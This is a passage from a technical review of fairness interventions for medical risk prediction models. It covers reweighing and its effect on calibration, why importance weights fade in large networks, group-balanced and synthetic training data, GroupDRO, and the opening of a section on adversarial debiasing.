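| Well, group A | 6,400 | 1.025 | 6,560 |
| Ill, group B | 200 | 1.80 | 360 |
| Well, group B | 1,800 | 0.911 | 1,640 |

Both groups now appear to have a prevalence of 18% (1,440 of 8,000 and 360 of 2,000), the same as the whole dataset. For learning methods that cannot use weights, Kamiran and Calders resample to the same totals. Here that means duplicating 160 ill patients in B and 160 well patients in A, and removing 160 ill patients from A and 160 well patients from B. They choose these cases either at random or by starting with those closest to the decision boundary.

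Kamiran and Calders developed the method to achieve demographic parity in areas such as hiring, where the recorded decisions may themselves be unjust. In medicine, the same weights are appropriate when a difference in prevalence between groups is an artifact of data collection, but not when the difference is real.

The most drastic option gives all four combinations equal total weight. The next table compares the options, with weights scaled to average 1. The last column shows how many patients would remain if the developer reached the same balance only by discarding cases. This number is 10,000 divided by the largest weight.

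| What is balanced | Apparent prevalence in A / B | Largest weight | Patients left after subsampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20% / 10% | 1 | 10,000 |
| Group | 20% / 10% | 2.5 (everyone in B) | 4,000 |
| Label | 53% / 34% | 2.78 (everyone ill) | 3,600 |
| Reweighing | 18% / 18% | 1.80 (ill in B) | 5,556 |
| Group and label | 50% / 50% | 12.5 (ill in B) | 800 |

Under the last option, 200 people make up a quarter of the weighted training set. A large network can memorise them, including details peculiar to them, without doing any better on new patients from the same group. Subsampling avoids the heavy weights but discards 92% of the data.

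### The effect on calibration

Balancing by group alone need not disturb calibration within the groups, because it leaves each group's prevalence unchanged. Every other option in the table changes at least one group's apparent prevalence, and the scores change with it.

Consider the patients in B who look alike to the model and whose true odds of illness are r. (Odds are the risk divided by one minus the risk.) After reweighing, each ill patient among them counts 1.80 times and each well patient 0.911 times, so a model that fits the weighted data gives them odds of r × 1.80/0.911, almost twice the true value. Undoing this requires the reverse multiplication, which we can also write in terms of prevalence:

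true odds = predicted odds × [π / (1 − π)] / [π* / (1 − π*)]

Here π is the group's real prevalence and π* is its prevalence in the weighted training data. For group B, the factor is (0.10/0.90) / (0.18/0.82), or about 0.506. A score of 0.50 corresponds to odds of 1, and multiplying by the factor gives odds of 0.506, or a risk of about 0.34. For group A, the factor is 1.139, so the same score corresponds to a risk of about 0.53.

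The formula assumes that the model's scores for B reflect the 18% prevalence in the weighted data and are otherwise well calibrated. If the weights had little effect on the model, its scores may still reflect the original 10%, and the formula would wrongly lower a correct score of 0.50 to 0.34. To check, the developer can compare the average score with the observed rate of illness in unweighted patients from B who were not used in training. Estimating the shift from such data is safer still. The developer fits a constant for each group and adds it to the log-odds of that group's scores. For B, the constant should be near −0.68 if the formula holds.

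Repairing the scores requires knowing each patient's group at the time of use, and it also cancels much of reweighing's effect on the error rates. With reweighed scores, a shared threshold of 0.50 flags patients in group A once their risk reaches 0.53 and patients in group B once it reaches 0.34. If the model can recognise the group, reweighing therefore acts like setting a separate risk threshold for each group, and repairing the scores restores a single threshold. The repair preserves only improvements in how the model ranks patients, such as those gained when it stops using a shortcut.

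Van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022) measured the damage that balancing does to calibration in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*. They used data from 3,369 premenopausal women with a tumour in or near an ovary. About 20% of the tumours were malignant. They trained logistic regression models on the original data and on data balanced by label, without regard to subgroups, in three ways: random undersampling of benign cases, random oversampling of malignant ones, and SMOTE, which creates artificial cases by interpolating between a real case and its nearest neighbours.

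The AUROC was 0.79 to 0.80 regardless of the correction. Calibration was nearly perfect without correction, but the corrected models greatly overestimated the risk of cancer. Their calibration intercepts, which measure the shift needed on the log-odds scale, ranged from −1.32 to −1.50. The formula above gives about −1.44 for this training set, in which 518 of 2,695 women had a malignant tumour.

At a threshold of 0.5, the corrections raised sensitivity from about 30% to between 69% and 75%, but lowered specificity (the share of benign cases classified as benign) from 96% to between 74% and 78%. Lowering the uncorrected model's threshold to 0.192, the training prevalence, had much the same effect without distorting the predicted risks. In simulations where 1% of patients were ill, no correction raised the median AUROC, and undersampling often lowered it.

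These models were small, with three predictors in the cancer study. More flexible models may rank patients better after resampling, but calibration remains a problem. *Development of a Machine Learning-Based Predictive Model and Clinically Oriented Web Application*, a paper on deaths after cardiac surgery, cites a study in which resampling improved apparent discrimination for some machine learning algorithms but often left them predicting too many events.

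### Why weights can lose their effect

Weights determine which errors a simple model makes, because it cannot fit every training case. They can have less effect on a large network, which often can fit every case. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs, with 5,000 images of each, and gave one class up to 256 times the weight of the other. Early in training, the networks predicted the more heavily weighted class more often. After 1,000 passes through the data, the weights no longer had a clear effect. On average, 82% of the differently weighted networks agreed on a test image, about the same as the 78% agreement among networks that differed only in their random starting point.

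The mathematics of the loss function helps to explain this. For a case that the network already classifies correctly by a wide margin m on the log-odds scale, the usual loss is close to e^(−m). Multiplying it by a weight w gives

w × e^(−m) = e^(−(m − ln w))

so a weight of 1.80 has the same effect as reducing the margin by ln 1.80, or 0.59. That matters while margins are around 1. If the network can separate the training cases completely, however, it can keep lowering the loss by increasing all the margins without limit, and a shift of 0.59 becomes negligible. For linear models, theorists have proved that training then converges to the boundary that lies as far as possible from the nearest cases on either side. That boundary depends on where the cases are and not on how much each one counts. Duplicating a case does not move it, so oversampling has the same weakness as weighting.

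Subsampling can have a lasting effect because it removes some of the cases that determine the boundary. When Byrd and Lipton removed part of one class, the network's predictions shifted towards the other class, and weighting the loss did not shift them back. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) proves, for a simplified classifier, that discarding data until all groups are the same size can lower the worst group's error if the data have heavy tails, meaning that extreme cases are fairly common. A large group contains more extreme cases than a small one, and these can determine the boundary.

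Early stopping ends training while the importance weights still affect the model. L2 regularisation, which penalises large parameters and so stops the margins from growing without limit, also preserves some of their effect. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, did not preserve it. Byrd and Lipton object that the strength of a fairness correction then depends on settings unrelated to fairness, which nobody has a principled way to choose. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (2021) adds that keeping the weights effective may not improve performance on new data. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) again found that their effect disappeared over long training.

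The problem is often milder in practice than in these experiments. Byrd and Lipton also tested a language model that developers usually fine-tune for three or four passes, and the most extreme weights took more than 100 passes to lose their effect. A developer who weights a network and trains it briefly will probably get some of the intended shift, but has to measure it to know how much. This is another reason to estimate the calibration repair from data instead of relying on the factor of 0.506.

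### Simple balancing on standard benchmarks

*Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) compared reweighting with subsampling on four non-medical benchmarks: photographs of celebrities, pictures of birds, pairs of sentences and online comments. In each benchmark, an attribute such as the background behind a bird is correlated with the label. The team tried 50 combinations of training settings for each method and ran each combination five times. The reweighting methods drew cases from the smaller groups more often rather than multiplying their losses. The last column of the table shows the change in worst-group accuracy when the researchers allowed only weak regularisation and no early stopping.

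| Method | Worst-group accuracy | Change with weak regularisation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 73.5% | −9.4 points |
| Subsampling by label | 69.6% | −8.5 points |
| Reweighting by label | 76.2% | −6.5 points |
| Subsampling by label and attribute | 78.8% | −1.5 points |
| Reweighting by label and attribute | 78.4% | −12.0 points |
| GroupDRO | 80.5% | −10.3 points |

Subsampling by label and attribute performed almost as well without regularisation as with it, as the theory would suggest, and was about eight times faster than ordinary training. On the bird pictures, it raised worst-group accuracy from 85.5% to 89.1% using only 224 of 4,795 images, 56 from each combination of bird type and background. Subsampling by label alone did worse than ordinary training. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that random removal can eliminate the few cases in the smallest group.

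These results depend on knowing the attribute during model selection. The researchers used worst-group accuracy on a validation set to choose the training settings and the stopping point. When they used average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell by 10 to 24 points, depending on the method. A hospital with few records of race or sex may therefore gain more by using them to select the model than to balance the training data.

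The benchmarks are also unusually favourable to discarding data. All the networks were pretrained on large general image or text datasets, and Idrissi and colleagues wonder whether the tasks are too easy. The bird task contains a strong shortcut that balancing removes. In a medical dataset with only a few dozen ill patients in the smallest group, subsampling the same way could leave too few cases for a model to learn the disease.

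In *Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation*, Saini, Hernandez and colleagues (2025) tested whether Kamiran and Calders' weights are a good choice even for models that do respond to weights. They compared these weights with equal weights and with weights from a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the best weights found so far. They used 11 tabular datasets, two of which came from screening for depression after childbirth at a Los Angeles hospital. For each method and dataset, they trained 1,000 random forests (models that average many decision trees) on each of 20 splits of the data, and scored the range of trade-offs between performance and fairness that the forests offered.

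The formula's weights did not perform significantly differently from equal weights, whether fairness was measured by demographic parity or by similar rates of missed cases. The evolved weights did better overall, but mostly on demographic parity, and Saini and colleagues note that a model can improve demographic parity simply by making worse predictions for everyone. When they measured accuracy and the gap in missed-case rates, the evolved weights beat both alternatives only on the two childbirth datasets. When they used AUROC instead of accuracy, the evolved weights did not beat both alternatives on either of those datasets.

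The comparison also favors the genetic algorithm, because the team identified the best trade-offs from test results, and 1,000 different sets of weights offer more variety to pick from than 1,000 repetitions of the same weights. A developer could not select a model this way, because they have to choose one before seeing the test results.

### Collecting a more balanced dataset

The best-known evidence for balanced medical data comes from a study that changed which patients were in the training set rather than repeating some of them. In *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis*, Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues (2020) trained networks to detect 14 chest conditions using sets of 48,568 X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The share of women was 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. They kept the number of images with each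 disease the same for both sexes, so that differences in prevalence could not explain the results, and repeated the experiment on 20 random splits.

Networks trained only on men did worse on women, and vice versa. Even when one sex made up 25% of the training set, average AUROC for that sex was significantly lower than after balanced training. Networks trained on equal numbers of men and women did about as well on each sex as networks trained on that sex alone. The pattern held for three network designs and on CheXpert.

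A set with 25% women contains about 12,000 images of women, and the balanced set about 24,000. Oversampling the first set to 50% would show the network the same 12,000 images twice as often. The experiment therefore strongly supports recruiting more women, but only indirectly supports repeating images a developer already has. It also doesn't show that balance removes every gap, because the difference in detecting pneumothorax persisted even after training on women alone.

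Equal numbers from each group may not be the best target if one group's images are more varied or harder to learn from. Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, propose a measure, AEquity, for deciding whom to recruit. They trained a small network to compress and reconstruct 1,024 chest X-rays, half from Black and half from White patients. They estimated how many cases each group needs from how the network's error fell as the sample grew. Depending on the result, they built a training set of 30,000 images that either balanced the groups or prioritized one.

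With a standard image network, the difference in AUROC between White and Black patients shrank by 29% to 96.5%, depending on the finding. For atelectasis, AUROC rose in both groups, from 0.64 to 0.69 in Black patients and from 0.69 to 0.70 in White patients. The 29% reduction was for consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material), where AUROC fell in both groups, from 0.65 to 0.61 in Black patients and from 0.67 to 0.63 in White patients.

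The researchers also used a larger network to compare AEquity with group-balanced training, a baseline that more elaborate methods have often failed to beat on medical images. AEquity indicated that one group should get priority for five of the nine findings. For two of these, AUROC in Black patients was higher with AEquity than with balanced training (0.784 versus 0.771 for pneumonia and 0.744 versus 0.736 for consolidation). For the other three, it was slightly lower in both groups. The method may help a hospital decide whom to recruit next, but these results do not show that it reliably beats training on equal numbers from each group.

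### Synthetic cases

If a hospital cannot recruit more patients, it can generate artificial patient data. SMOTE's interpolation suits tables of numbers better than images, because averaging two X-rays produces an image of two overlapping chests. Researchers therefore use diffusion models for images. These models learn to turn random noise into realistic images that match a description, such as a diagnosis and the patient's sex.

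Ktena, Wiles and colleagues (2024), in *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts*, added synthetic images to real training data for three kinds of medical image. They generated equal numbers of synthetic images for each value of an attribute, such as sex or hospital, while keeping the original mix of diagnoses. For chest X-rays, they trained on 201,055 CheXpert images and tested on images from a different source, the NIH. Average AUROC for five conditions rose by 5.2% in relative terms, and the gap between the sexes shrank by 44.6%.

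For skin conditions, the researchers kept at most 100 training cases from the less represented sex. Compared with the baseline, adding synthetic images raised sensitivity for three skin cancers by 27.3% on patients from the same source and by 63.5% on Australian patients, again in relative terms. It also made the gap between the sexes 7.5 times smaller among the Australian patients. Ordinary oversampling also helped but narrowed the gap only slightly.

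The X-ray test used images from a hospital wholly new to the generator (NIH), but the diffusion model for skin had already been trained on unlabelled images from the Australian source. The measured benefit of synthetic images also depends heavily on the baseline. On lymph node slides, nearly all of the gain came from random colour changes, a simple adjustment for differences in staining. Combining synthetic images with these changes improved accuracy at a new hospital by 48.5% over plain training, but by only 3.2% over training with the colour changes alone.

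Moroianu, Bluethgen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models*, worked on a larger scale, training a diffusion model on MIMIC-CXR and generating 565,154 chest X-rays. For each real report, they requested images of the same findings in a man and a woman from each of four racial or ethnic groups. Apart from the images that failed a quality check, this makes disease equally common in every group, as Kamiran and Calders' weights do.

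The team compared several ways of using these synthetic images to train a disease classifier. The usual approach is to mix them with 66,000 real X-rays. The alternative is pretraining, in which the classifier learns first from the synthetic images and then from the real ones. The table shows average AUROC.

| Test data | Real images only | Real and synthetic mixed | Synthetic first, then real |
|---|---|---|---|
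| MIMIC-CXR (same source) | 0.772 | 0.770 | 0.798 |
| CheXpert | 0.700 | 0.730 | 0.732 |
| NIH | 0.661 | 0.696 | 0.726 |
| PadChest | 0.721 | 0.753 | 0.781 |
| VinDr | 0.641 | 0.641 | 0.683 |

Pretraining did best on every dataset, although its lead over mixing on CheXpert was negligible. A pretrained classifier given fewer than 10,000 real images matched one trained on all 66,000 real images and no synthetic ones.

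The effect of pretraining on disparities depends on the measure. On MIMIC-CXR, the AUROC gap between the best- and worst-served combinations of sex and race was 0.149 both before and after pretraining. For combinations of sex and age, the gap fell by 5% to 25% on three datasets but rose from 0.295 to 0.315 on PadChest, although AUROC improved there in all eight subgroups. Gaps in missed disease shrank on all four datasets with enough demographic data, by about 19% on average. Across age and sex, these gaps were smallest for classifiers trained only on synthetic images, possibly because later training on real images brings back the real differences in prevalence.

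The study does not establish that demographic balance caused the improvement. None of its training strategies used synthetic images with the original demographic mix, so the gains could have come from the number of images alone. The generator also needs real images of the groups it is meant to supplement, and it was trained on only 2,452 X-rays of Asian patients. A quality check discarded synthetic images whose apparent race did not match the request, leaving about 98,000 images of Asian patients and nearly 156,000 of each other group. Ktena and colleagues warn that a poor generator may produce the same few variants of a rare combination, or wrong images of it, and so lead the classifier to make confident mistakes about the patients it was supposed to help.

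## Training for the worst-served group: group distributionally robust optimisation

Resampling and reweighting fix each group's influence before training begins. Group distributionally robust optimisation (GroupDRO) changes it during training, by moving weight to whichever group has the highest loss at the time. Let L_A and L_B be the average losses in groups A and B of the running example. Ordinary training minimises 0.8 × L_A + 0.2 × L_B, while GroupDRO minimises the larger of the two:

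max(L_A, L_B)

This is minimax fairness with the training loss as the measure of performance. A small improvement in group A can no longer offset a large decline in group B. The group with the lower loss can still get worse, though, until its loss matches the other group's.

### How the group weights change

The usual algorithm comes from Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. Every group starts with the same weight, and training repeats five steps:

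1. Draw a batch of cases, with each group equally likely.
2. Compute each group's average loss in the batch.
3. Multiply each group's weight by exp(η × its loss), where the step size η controls how fast the weights change.
4. Divide the weights by their sum, so that they again add up to 1.
5. Update the model to reduce the weighted sum of the group losses.

An earlier algorithm picked the group with the highest loss at every step, which sometimes made training unstable. The gradual version takes about as long as ordinary training.

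If the loss stays at 0.30 in A and 0.22 in B, and η = 0.01, each step multiplies the ratio of A's weight to B's by exp(0.01 × 0.08). After 100 steps the ratio is exp(0.08), or 1.083, so A's weight is about 0.52 and B's about 0.48. After 1,000 steps A's weight is 0.69, and after 10,000 it is almost 1. Ordinary training gives B a weight of 0.2, so B's weight is higher than in ordinary training until about step 1,730 and lower after that. In real training, extra weight on A should lower A's loss, and the weights settle once the two losses are equal. If A's loss cannot fall that far, nearly all the weight ends up on A.

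With η = 1, the weights would reach that extreme within 100 steps. *Towards Fair and Robust Volumetric CT Classification* (2026) reports that on small datasets a large step size can shift nearly all the weight to a single hard group, and adds a penalty that pushes the weights back towards equal values. One group in that work, women with squamous cell carcinoma, had only five training cases.

### Why large networks need strong regularisation

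Like fixed weights, GroupDRO can lose its effect when a large network fits almost every training case. Every group's training loss is then close to zero, so GroupDRO has little basis for weighting one group above another, and ordinary training already minimises the largest group loss. Any remaining disparity appears only on new cases.

Sagawa and colleagues showed this on three of the benchmarks that Idrissi and colleagues later used. With standard settings, every network correctly classified at least 99% of the training cases in its worst group. The table gives worst-group accuracy on test cases, first for ordinary training and then for GroupDRO.

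| Training settings | Bird pictures | Celebrity photographs | Sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 60.0% / 76.9% | 41.1% / 41.1% | 65.7% / 66.4% |
| Strong L2 penalty | 21.3% / 84.6% | 37.8% / 86.7% | No benefit |
| Early stopping | 6.7% / 86.0% | 25.0% / 88.3% | 66.0% / 77.7% |

The strong penalties were 1,000 to 10,000 times the default. When a network cannot fit every training case, the training objective determines which errors remain. On the bird pictures, ordinary training with the strong penalty classified 35.7% of the worst group's training cases correctly, compared with 97.5% for GroupDRO.

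These rows overstate GroupDRO's advantage, because heavy regularisation made ordinary training worse on both sets of photographs. The researchers also tuned each method separately and tested training with fixed weights that balanced the groups. Balancing reached 88.0% on the birds and 83.3% on the celebrities, not far below GroupDRO's 91.4% and 88.9%. On the sentence pairs it reached 64.8%, below ordinary training (66.4%) and well below GroupDRO (77.7%). For convex models such as logistic regression, some fixed set of weights always gives the same solution as GroupDRO, so the algorithm's contribution is to find those weights. For neural networks, such weights may not exist.

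Regularised networks still overfit small groups more than large ones. On the bird pictures, accuracy was 15.4 points lower on test cases than on training cases in the smallest group, and 1.0 point lower in the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the number of training cases in the group and C is a constant the developer tunes. This raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% on the bird pictures and from 86.7% to 87.8% on the celebrity pictures, though average accuracy on the bird pictures fell by 2.9 points.

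### When the highest loss identifies the wrong group

In the running example, the model misses 40% of B's ill patients and only 20% of A's, yet GroupDRO moves weight to A. Part of the reason is that the disease is more common in A. Consider a model that knows nothing about individual patients and gives everyone the prevalence of their group. Its loss in a group with prevalence p is the entropy of the outcome:

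H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

An uninformed guess has a loss of 0.50 for A and 0.33 for B. Subtracting this from the model's loss shows how much the model improves on that guess.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| Entropy of the outcome | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Loss minus entropy | −0.20 | −0.11 |
| Weight after 100 steps, using the loss | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| Weight after 100 steps, using loss minus entropy | 0.48 | 0.52 |

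The improvement is smaller in B, so the adjusted weights move towards B. The size adjustment C/√n would reverse the order here only if C exceeded about 7, and Sagawa and colleagues tried values no higher than 5. The idea of subtracting a baseline comes from *Distributionally Robust Language Modeling* (2019), in which unadjusted robust training focused almost entirely on difficult topics such as long news stories.

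Adjusting for entropy corrects only for prevalence. A group's loss can also be high because its labels are wrong or its tests are uninformative. *Focus on the Common Good* (2021) flipped 20% of the training labels in one of three groups and used a model too simple to memorise the errors. GroupDRO then trained on that group alone. Something similar could happen with the "No Finding" labels that Zhang and colleagues audited. Those labels were least accurate for patients over 80, so GroupDRO with age groups could put much of its weight on wrong labels.

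*Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (2022) proposes comparing each group's loss with the lowest loss any available model could reach in that group. In a constructed case with one noisy and one noise-free group, GroupDRO left a group 0.21 above its best possible loss, while the proposed method left no group more than 0.03 above. The best possible loss is unknown in practice, so Konti, Tschand and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness*, estimate it by training models on each group alone and testing them on held-out patients. They then lower the estimate by a margin, which is larger for smaller groups, because an estimate that is too high would hide a real problem.

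They group patients by the combination of medical tests they received, and report up to 79% lower worst-group loss than competing methods. Their system also shares information between groups in a new way, so the adjusted objective may account for only part of the gain. With this kind of adjustment, a group whose tests are poor can have a high loss that still counts as the best achievable with the available data.

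Unlike these versions, *Worst-Group Equalized Odds Regularization for Multi-Attribute Fair Medical Image Classification* (2026) addresses missed disease directly. In each batch, its method finds the group whose ill patients have the lowest average score and the group whose well patients have the highest. In the running example, these would probably be B and A, respectively. When prevalence differs between groups, however, bringing each group's averages closer to those of the others conflicts with calibration, as Kleinberg and colleagues proved.

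### A large comparison on hospital records

Pfohl's 2020 study found that penalties on group differences made models worse for nearly every group. *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* (Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) tested whether training for the worst-served group avoids this. The study used three databases: STARR, with 212,140 patients from Stanford's hospitals; MIMIC-III, with 21,139 intensive care patients in Boston; and eICU, with 30,680 intensive care patients across the United States. On STARR, models predicted death in hospital, a stay of at least seven days and readmission within 30 days, using only information from before the admission. On MIMIC-III and eICU, they predicted death in hospital from the first 48 hours of intensive care.

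The researchers defined groups by age, by sex, or by race and ethnicity, one attribute at a time. Their baseline was pooled ERM, which is ordinary training on all patients together. They compared it with stratified training (a separate model for each group), balanced training (equal numbers from each group in every batch), and ordinary training with the settings and stopping point chosen by worst-group performance. They also tried five forms of GroupDRO, which differ in what determines a group's weight. In the table, s is the group's share of all patients, and the last column applies each form to the running example.

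| Form | What drives the weight | Group favoured in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Unadjusted | Loss | A |
| Entropy-adjusted | Loss − entropy | B |
| Favouring small groups | Loss + C/s | B if C is above about 0.02, otherwise A |
| Favouring large groups | Loss + C × √s | A |
| AUROC-based | 1 − AUROC | Whichever has the lower AUROC |

The pooled model for death in hospital on STARR had an AUROC of 0.827. AUROC was 0.85 for women and 0.78 for men. It was 0.80 for White patients, 0.82 for Black patients, and 0.84 for Asian and Hispanic patients. Both the youngest adults (18 to 29) and the oldest (75 to 89) had an AUROC of 0.73. Yet the groups' losses mostly followed their death rates, as in the running example. The death rates of the youngest and oldest, 0.7% and 4.1%, correspond to entropies of 0.04 and 0.17, so the unadjusted form would tend to give more weight to the oldest, even though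 the model ranked patients equally poorly within both groups.

With few exceptions, no approach beat pooled ERM overall, in the worst group or in any single group. The next table shows the main exceptions for individual groups when predicting death on STARR. Calibration error is the average gap between predicted and observed risk, so a negative change is an improvement.

| Approach | Group | Change | 95% interval |
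|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced training | Black patients | Calibration error −0.0035 | −0.0089 to −0.0005 |
| Separate models | Aged 18 to 29 | Calibration error −0.0030 | −0.0052 to −0.0006 |
| Separate models | Aged 30 to 44 | Calibration error −0.0027 | −0.0044 to −0.0016 |
| GroupDRO | Aged 75 to 89 | Calibration error −0.0037 | −0.0057 to −0.0005 |
| Selection by worst-group AUROC | Women | AUROC +0.007 | 0.0002 to 0.015 |
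| Selection by worst-group AUROC | "Other" race or ethnicity | AUROC +0.013 | 0.0025 to 0.027 |

The calibration gains are not negligible for such a rare outcome. Black patients had a death rate of 2.0%, and balanced training roughly halved their calibration error, from 0.65 to 0.30 percentage points. But some exceptions are likely to be due to chance. Each approach was compared on three measures in 13 groups, giving 39 intervals. If an approach made no real difference, about two of these would still exclude zero, one of them in its favour. GroupDRO had one success, which is about the number expected by chance.

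GroupDRO also raised calibration error and loss and lowered AUROC when patients were grouped by age, especially for younger patients. The entropy-adjusted form did the least damage and the AUROC-based form the most, possibly because AUROC is hard to measure in small samples. A batch of 512 patients contains, on average, 0.4 deaths among those aged 18 to 29, so that group's AUROC would usually be undefined if computed batch by batch. A group's AUROC also depends on which patients are in it. *Paradoxical inflation of prediction model performance measures in minority patient subgroups* describes a model of persistent opioid use after surgery that had a higher AUROC for Black than for White patients. The difference shrank when the researchers compared patients with similar characteristics.

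Results were similar on the other four tasks. For long stays, separate models and some forms of GroupDRO improved overall calibration but not the loss. For readmission, no method improved on pooled ERM. For deaths in intensive care, pooled ERM was best overall and in every group, including the worst.

Two features of the study may have put GroupDRO at a disadvantage. First, the researchers tuned the network size, learning rate and dropout for pooled ERM and reused them for GroupDRO. They used early stopping, but not the strong L2 penalties that had helped on photographs. Second, the STARR models received race, sex and age as inputs. A flexible network with this information can learn a different rule for each group where needed, so lowering one group's loss need not raise another's. In the photograph benchmarks, by contrast, a shortcut helped with most cases but misled the model on a few,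 which created a conflict between groups for GroupDRO to resolve.

### Whether more or better data would help

Pfohl and colleagues infer that improving on pooled ERM may require more patients from the groups concerned, or new measurements that make the outcome easier to predict, but their experiments tested neither. That several training methods failed does not show that collecting data would succeed, since faulty labels, for example, would stop either approach from working.

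One of their results does fit the idea that small groups lack data. Separate models rarely beat the pooled one, which suggests that each group benefits from the other groups' patients. But the study could have missed real effects in the smallest groups. The test set contained only about 40 deaths among Black patients and about 40 among patients aged 18 to 29, so the 95% intervals for AUROC were wide (0.77 to 0.87 and 0.64 to 0.80, respectively). Comparing two models on the same patients is more precise than these intervals suggest, but as the researchers acknowledge, "no improvement" in such groups often means no improvement large enough to detect.

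In *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, Tan, Shen and Chen (2026) trained models on 1,000 patients from one of 12 eICU hospitals, then added 1,000 more from the same hospital or another one. For Black patients, the best choice of added data raised accuracy by 4.2 points on average, the median choice raised it by 0.6, and the worst lowered it by 4.1. Neither the group's share of the training set nor the number of patients added from that group reliably predicted the benefit. More data from the same hospital generally helped but was usually not the best option.

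Like the estimates for Pfohl's smallest groups, these are based on few patients. In another experiment on MIMIC-IV, a later version of the Boston records, adding emergency patients to the training data for urgent admissions lowered accuracy for Black patients by 4.2 points. The urgent admissions included only 17 Black patients, so this change amounts to less than one person. The study is better evidence that data from another hospital can help less than expected than that any particular source does harm. It also doesn't contradict Larrazabal and colleagues' finding that including more women helped, since their additional images came from the same source.

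### A reported success in prostate cancer

Do, Ranganath and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Disparities in Prostate Cancer Survival Prediction Through Fairness‐Aware Machine Learning Models*, report that GroupDRO did help. They predicted survival after prostate removal in 418,968 US patients. Their main measure was the C-index, a counterpart of AUROC for survival. It is the probability that, of two patients, the one with the higher predicted risk dies first. The within-group version compares patients in the same group, and the cross-group version compares a patient in the group with one outside it. The table gives the result for the standard model first, then for GroupDRO.

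| Group | Patients | Within-group C-index | Cross-group C-index | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 328,937 | 0.690 / 0.688 | 0.699 / 0.693 | 0.429 / 0.439 |
| Black | 55,275 | 0.681 / 0.693 | 0.678 / 0.696 | 0.518 / 0.299 |
| Hispanic | 18,648 | 0.685 / 0.687 | 0.689 / 0.697 | 0.385 / 0.345 |
| Asian | 7,846 | 0.667 / 0.668 | 0.696 / 0.707 | 0.363 / 0.413 |
| Other | 8,262 | 0.676 / 0.688 | 0.686 / 0.692 | 0.379 / 0.293 |

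Black patients gained most, and the overall C-index fell only from 0.694 to 0.689. Unlike the STARR models, these did not receive race as an input. Black patients had lower survival than White patients, and the standard model underestimated risk for Black patients in its highest-risk category. A model without race has to fit one rule to groups whose survival differs, and GroupDRO can shift that rule towards the worst-served group. The network was also small, with 32 units per layer.

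The evidence has several weaknesses, however. GroupDRO hardly improved the within-group ranking for Asian patients, which was the worst of any group. The standard model's overall calibration error was 0.437, which by the paper's definition means that its survival probabilities were wrong by 44 percentage points on average. GroupDRO reduced this only to 43 points. Even the improved figure for Black patients, 30 points, is too large for counselling patients. The paper describes a training set and a validation set but no separate test set. The confidence intervals are also surprisingly narrow for the small groups. For the within-group C-index, the interval for Asian patients is only 1.5 times as wide as that for White patients, although there are 42 times as many White patients.

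Do and colleagues also added the whole cohort to the objective as an extra group, to protect overall performance. Adding it cannot change the maximum, because the average over all patients is never higher than the highest group average. It could have an effect only if the algorithm spreads weight over several groups at once.

### Groups missing from the objective

GroupDRO does not protect a group that nobody has specified. Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, prove that any set of groups contains at least one that, if omitted, is served worse by some solution to the robust problem for the remaining groups than by ordinary training, unless ordinary training already solves that problem. This is because ordinary training already has the lowest average loss, so a model that lowers the loss in one group generally raises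 it in another.

Specifying the groups imprecisely may do less harm than leaving one out. Sagawa and colleagues repeated the celebrity experiment with "wearing lipstick" in place of sex and added four irrelevant attributes, which gave 64 groups. Worst-group accuracy was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% when training used the correct groups and 37.8% with ordinary training.

Gourabathina and colleagues propose a method that needs no group labels, so it can be used when the relevant groups are unknown. It starts from an ordinary trained model, gives more weight to cases in which that model assigned a low probability to the true label, and learns a small correction limited to the features that vary most among those cases. This raised worst-group accuracy over ordinary training by 6.1 points on MIMIC-IV and by 0.9 points on GRACE, an international registry of patients with heart attacks and related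 conditions. Mislabelled patients also tend to receive low probabilities for their recorded label, so the method may share GroupDRO's sensitivity to label errors.

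## Adversarial debiasing and penalties on group differences

Reweighting and GroupDRO change how much each group counts in training. Adversarial debiasing and penalties on group differences add a second training goal, which is to make the model's internal features or its scores similar across groups. Adversarial debiasing uses a second network to detect the remaining difference, while a penalty measures it with a formula.

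### The second network and the reversed gradient

An adversarially trained classifier has three parts. An encoder turns the image or record into a list of features. A disease head predicts the diagnosis from those features. A second network, the adversary, tries to predict the sensitive attribute from the same features. Each training step then works as follows:

1. The encoder computes features for a batch of patients, and the other two parts make their predictions.
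2. The disease head changes its parameters to lower the disease loss, L_disease.
3. The adversary changes its parameters to lower its own loss, L_group.
4. The encoder changes its parameters to lower L_disease − λ × L_group, which means helping the disease head and hindering the adversary.

The developer chooses λ, the strength of the correction, and discards the adversary after training.

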